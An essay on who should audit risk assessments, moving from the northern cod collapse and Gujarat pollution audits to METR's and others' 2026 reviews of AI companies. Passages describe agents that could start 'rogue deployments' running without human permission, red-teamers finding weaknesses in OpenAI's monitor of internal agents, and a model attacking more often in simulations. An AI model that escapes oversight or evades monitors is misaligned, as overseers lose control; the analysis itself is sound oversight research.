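In 1986 the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association, whose members' catches had been falling, sponsored a review by researchers at Memorial University. Keats and his co-authors wrote it in four weeks, using the same data as the government's scientists. They concluded that those scientists had repeatedly underestimated fishing mortality and so had considerably overestimated the abundance of cod.

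The department's own scientific committee reached the same conclusion as the Keats report that autumn, after George Winters's internal dissent. The department still dismissed the report as superficial and written to suit its sponsor. Hutchings and colleagues recount that a scientist who later chaired the committee's steering group called the analysis "somewhat naive" and easy to discount.

The sponsor's interest and the hurried schedule were good reasons to check the work, but the committee had already checked it and knew that the main finding was right. The association's funding gave the department an excuse not to answer, although nothing suggests that the money changed the result.

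The government commissioned the next review itself, appointing a panel in 1987 under Lee Alverson, an American fisheries scientist, to explain the poor inshore catches. The panel worked mainly from the department's data. It agreed that past assessments had overestimated the stock, but it accepted that the stock had grown since 1977 and did not blame the inshore decline on the trawlers alone. Ministers could take this as reassurance, and the 1988 quota was 266,000 tonnes.

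By early 1989 the department had cut its own estimate, and the fisheries minister asked a third panel, chaired by Harris, to review the science. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) reported that fishing mortality had been at least double the target since 1977 and was now 0.45 or higher. The panel thought that "false data signals" had lulled the scientists, and that they might have taken the inshore fishermen's doubts as a warning if they had not been too committed to the idea that their strategy was working. It asked the department to cut fishing mortality to 0.30 or less immediately and to 0.20 as soon as possible, and called for peer review by outside scientists.

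Research funding came quickly, but the cut in fishing was slower. According to the scientists' figures for 1991, a fishing mortality of 0.30 would have allowed a catch of about 143,000 tonnes, but the Minister set the quota a third higher, at 190,000 tonnes. University scientists gained a regular place in the assessment meetings only in 1993, after the fishery had closed.

Harris's panel was also too optimistic. Less than two and a half years before the closure, it saw no immediate threat to the survival of the stock. The panel ran several analyses of its own and warned that the data were unreliable, but it had no other data. Outsiders who depend on insiders' data can correct the insiders' reasoning, but they will still inherit most of the errors in the data.

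### Advice from outside any one government

International review alone is not enough to correct an overconfident official assessment. A committee of international fisheries scientists reviewed the northern cod assessment in June 1986 and also settled on an estimate between those implied by the surveys and the catch rates.

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), founded in 1902, has a more elaborate system. Scientists from its 20 member countries pool their data and assess the stocks in working groups. Every few years, outside reviewers examine the data and methods used for a stock. A committee with a member from each country agrees the advice. ICES publishes it before ministers negotiate the quotas, with a table of other possible catches and their expected effects, so no single minister can edit the advice and nobody can quietly drop the lowest option.

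Ministers can still ignore the scientific advice, as they did with Northern Shelf cod for 2026. Most of the scientists also work for national governments, and the governments that request the advice help pay for it and choose the objectives it must serve.

ICES can also be quicker to recheck bad news than good news. It first advised a 2019 catch of about 318,000 tonnes of north-east Atlantic mackerel, then raised the figure to about 770,000 tonnes after a special review of how the model used tagging data. The review may well have been right, but Satterthwaite's simulations show why a body that holds such reviews mostly after alarming results will drift towards optimism.

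The United States gives its scientists more power. Regional councils, many of whose members come from the fishing industry, set annual catch limits. Since Congress amended the fisheries law in 2006, they may not set a limit above the level that their scientific and statistical committees recommend. Under a similar law, the Canadian minister could not have set a limit of 190,000 tonnes for 1991, because the scientists' highest option was 170,000. He could still have chosen 170,000, which would have meant fishing at double the target rate.

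The main weakness of a ceiling is that it will be too high if the scientists overestimate the stock. Another weakness is that each council appoints its own committee, which can include federal scientists who work on the assessments. The council also chooses how much risk of overfishing to accept, which affects the ceiling. Finally, the law constrains councils more than it constrains the politicians above them. In 2017 the US Commerce Department lengthened the season for private anglers catching red snapper in federal waters in the Gulf of Mexico from three days to 42, while acknowledging that the anglers would exceed their limit.

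### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment with factory pollution audits in India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state of Gujarat required many factories to have an auditor measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years.

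Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

The engineers also took measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limits. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new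 one, so the improvement did not come just from finding more honest people.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might do little without the spot checks.

An AI model is also harder to audit than a chimney. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions, compare them with a legal limit, and return the next week to check again. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make standardised, cleanly verifiable claims about safety, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it.

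A risk report contains many factual statements, such as test scores, counts of incidents and survey answers. Unlike a claim such as "severe misalignment is very unlikely", these could be spot-checked now. If an assessor has wrongly approved five of 50 such statements, a second assessor who rechecks ten of the 50 at random has a 69% chance of catching at least one of the errors.

### METR's review of a risk report

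In one outside review of an AI company, METR caught an error of this kind. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free access to models. In March 2026 it began reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company based this argument mainly on its survey of 16 employees.

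Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that Anthropic's headline result, that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, was wrong. One of the five people Anthropic had questioned again never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. It told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up, and one did not answer.

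"Below 50%" was also the lowest answer available. An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was one in a thousand, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low. The wording also favoured a low answer, because the table with the key question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR's broader objection was that AI could speed up research dangerously before reaching the full automation Anthropic had tried to rule out. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis, for example, progress could accelerate greatly even with people still choosing the direction.

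METR therefore judged the evidence inadequate and wrote that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so.

This verdict is reasonable, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But evidence from months of public use doesn't exist when a model is about to be released. A reviewer with the same papers in February would have had to object. By May the decision had long been made, and Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

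METR's review affected the public record. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer, so it wrote a second version of the review on that assumption. It published both versions and recommended that people read the original. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not do so.

### One review of four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also provided unpublished information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

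METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, an improvement on earlier agreements.

Any company could leave the exercise before approving the disclosures, without the public knowing. Readers can see that four companies finished but can't tell whether a fifth started. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published findings will be too reassuring even if each one is correct.

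METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that its need for good relations with companies affected how hard it argued over redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. This is a sensible rule for any one claim, but applying it only to unflattering claims would bias the whole report in the companies' favour.

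### Assessors inside the company

Since the autumn of 2026, some assessors have worked inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes.

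METR had begun work at Anthropic in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, with about 15 staff interviews and no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

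The access let METR compare what Anthropic believed with what it published. In August the company had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. The public statement matched the central estimate but omitted the range around it, so readers would have mistaken a best guess for an upper limit. No outsider could have noticed this without the private text.

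METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, just over 16 weeks later, and an early warning loses much of its use in that time.

#### Redactions and refusals

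Readers have to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it removed information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to make AI progress faster could itself add to the danger. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

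METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which conclusions depended on it. It also published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. As a further safeguard, a second body, such as a government institute, could be allowed to read the full text and state publicly whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, which would reveal nothing to rivals.

Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Partway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers should therefore treat this split as unverified, which matters because proposals to pace AI by limiting computing power depend on it.

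METR's terms varied widely within a single year:

| METR's work | What METR could use | Could a company block it? | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February report | Risk report, survey questions, other unpublished material | Yes | None |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and unpublished information from four companies | Not the final text, but it could leave earlier | Some, noted where METR thought them important |
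| Review of Anthropic's August chapter on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Yes | None |
| Study of Anthropic's pace of progress | Unreleased models' scores, training data, interviews | No | Most of the key evidence |

A lack of redactions does not show that a company was open with its reviewers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, but it was based only on the company's own account. The heaviest redactions came where METR saw the most information.

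#### Payment and dependence

Anthropic's other embedded assessor is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet.

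This resembles the old system in Gujarat, where the factory chose and paid its auditor. Accenture won't necessarily soften its findings, since it has a large business and a reputation to lose, but the Gujarat auditors had reputations too. Having each leading developer pay a few million dollars a year into a common fund would remove the doubt.

An assessor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR needs continued access to do its work, and it acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions.

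OpenAI has spread the work more widely, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four assessors have an advantage over one because they can contradict one another. The risk is that a problem falls outside all their scopes.

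Outside assessors can find weaknesses even in a short visit. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found some. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. A good agreement would also include funding for a return visit to check the fixes.

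### Government institutes and the EU Code

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so no developer can cut their budgets. But both still rely largely on developers for timely access to models. The US centre had only one week with Opus 4.6, which was too short for much more than a preliminary assessment.

Neither institute has anything like the American fishery committees' power to set a ceiling. OpenAI released Astra even though the UK institute had found that the model attacked more often in simulations than earlier models did. The safeguards may have justified the release, but OpenAI had no duty to explain this to the institute. A government could require developers to publish a reply to each adverse finding before release, which would create that duty without giving the institute a veto.

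The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a requirement. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for the most serious risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk, which adds to the safety margin the Code already requires.

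Both exceptions are sensible, but the second will often apply while assessors are scarce. The developer also normally chooses the evaluator. The EU's AI Office could follow Gujarat's example by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, assigning them at random, and repeating a sample of their tests.

### People, security and shared assumptions

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it has a harder time finding people who understand the models well enough to challenge the companies that build them. Those companies want to hire the same people. During the work at Anthropic, one member of the METR team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A rule against joining a company for a year after assessing it would be a stronger safeguard, but it might make assessors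 even harder to recruit.

Access to secret models also makes an assessor worth attacking. METR (2026) describes two incidents it treated as near misses. In March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security.

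Secrecy can also reduce the quality of assessments. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This prevents leaks, but fewer colleagues can find mistakes. If strong security becomes a condition of access, small groups will drop out, leaving the work to large firms that are more likely to have other business with the developer.

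Assessors and developers can also share blind spots. In September 2023 METR published an article that set out the basic parts of a responsible scaling policy and explained why it found the idea promising. It now reviews companies that follow such policies. It may be more ready to criticise how a company applies its thresholds than to question whether thresholds are the right tool.

Shared data have the same effect, as they did for Harris's panel. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 on one index, using Anthropic's own version of that index. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4, a difference that Anthropic's data alone would not have revealed. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

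When METR began working inside Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An assessor with an employee's access can see what employees see, but needs tests that the company did not design to find what employees have missed.

### A checklist for judging an assessor

No AI assessor would pass all of these at present. The questions still show where an assessment is weakest.

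1. Who chose the assessor, and who pays? The safest answer is that somebody other than the developer did both. If the developer pays, the fee should be fixed in advance and make up a small part of the assessor's income.

2. What else does the assessor want from the developer? Count future access, free use of models, other contracts and jobs for its staff.

3. Which data did the assessor collect or test itself? If it worked only from the developer's account, treat the result as a check of the reasoning.

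4. What did the developer refuse, withdraw or leave out of scope? The assessor should list these, and readers should treat each one as unverified.

5. Can the developer veto, delay or redact the findings, or leave the exercise unnoticed? A delay should have a fixed limit.

6. Which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, and has anybody else with full access confirmed them?

7. Did the findings arrive before the decision, and did the decision maker have to answer them? Compare the dates. Harris's panel reported in time, but the Minister could set a higher quota without giving a scientific reason.

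8. Has anyone repeated a random sample of the assessor's work?

9. How have the assessor's past judgements turned out? Look for errors in both directions, because an assessor that always finds danger is no more use than one that never does.
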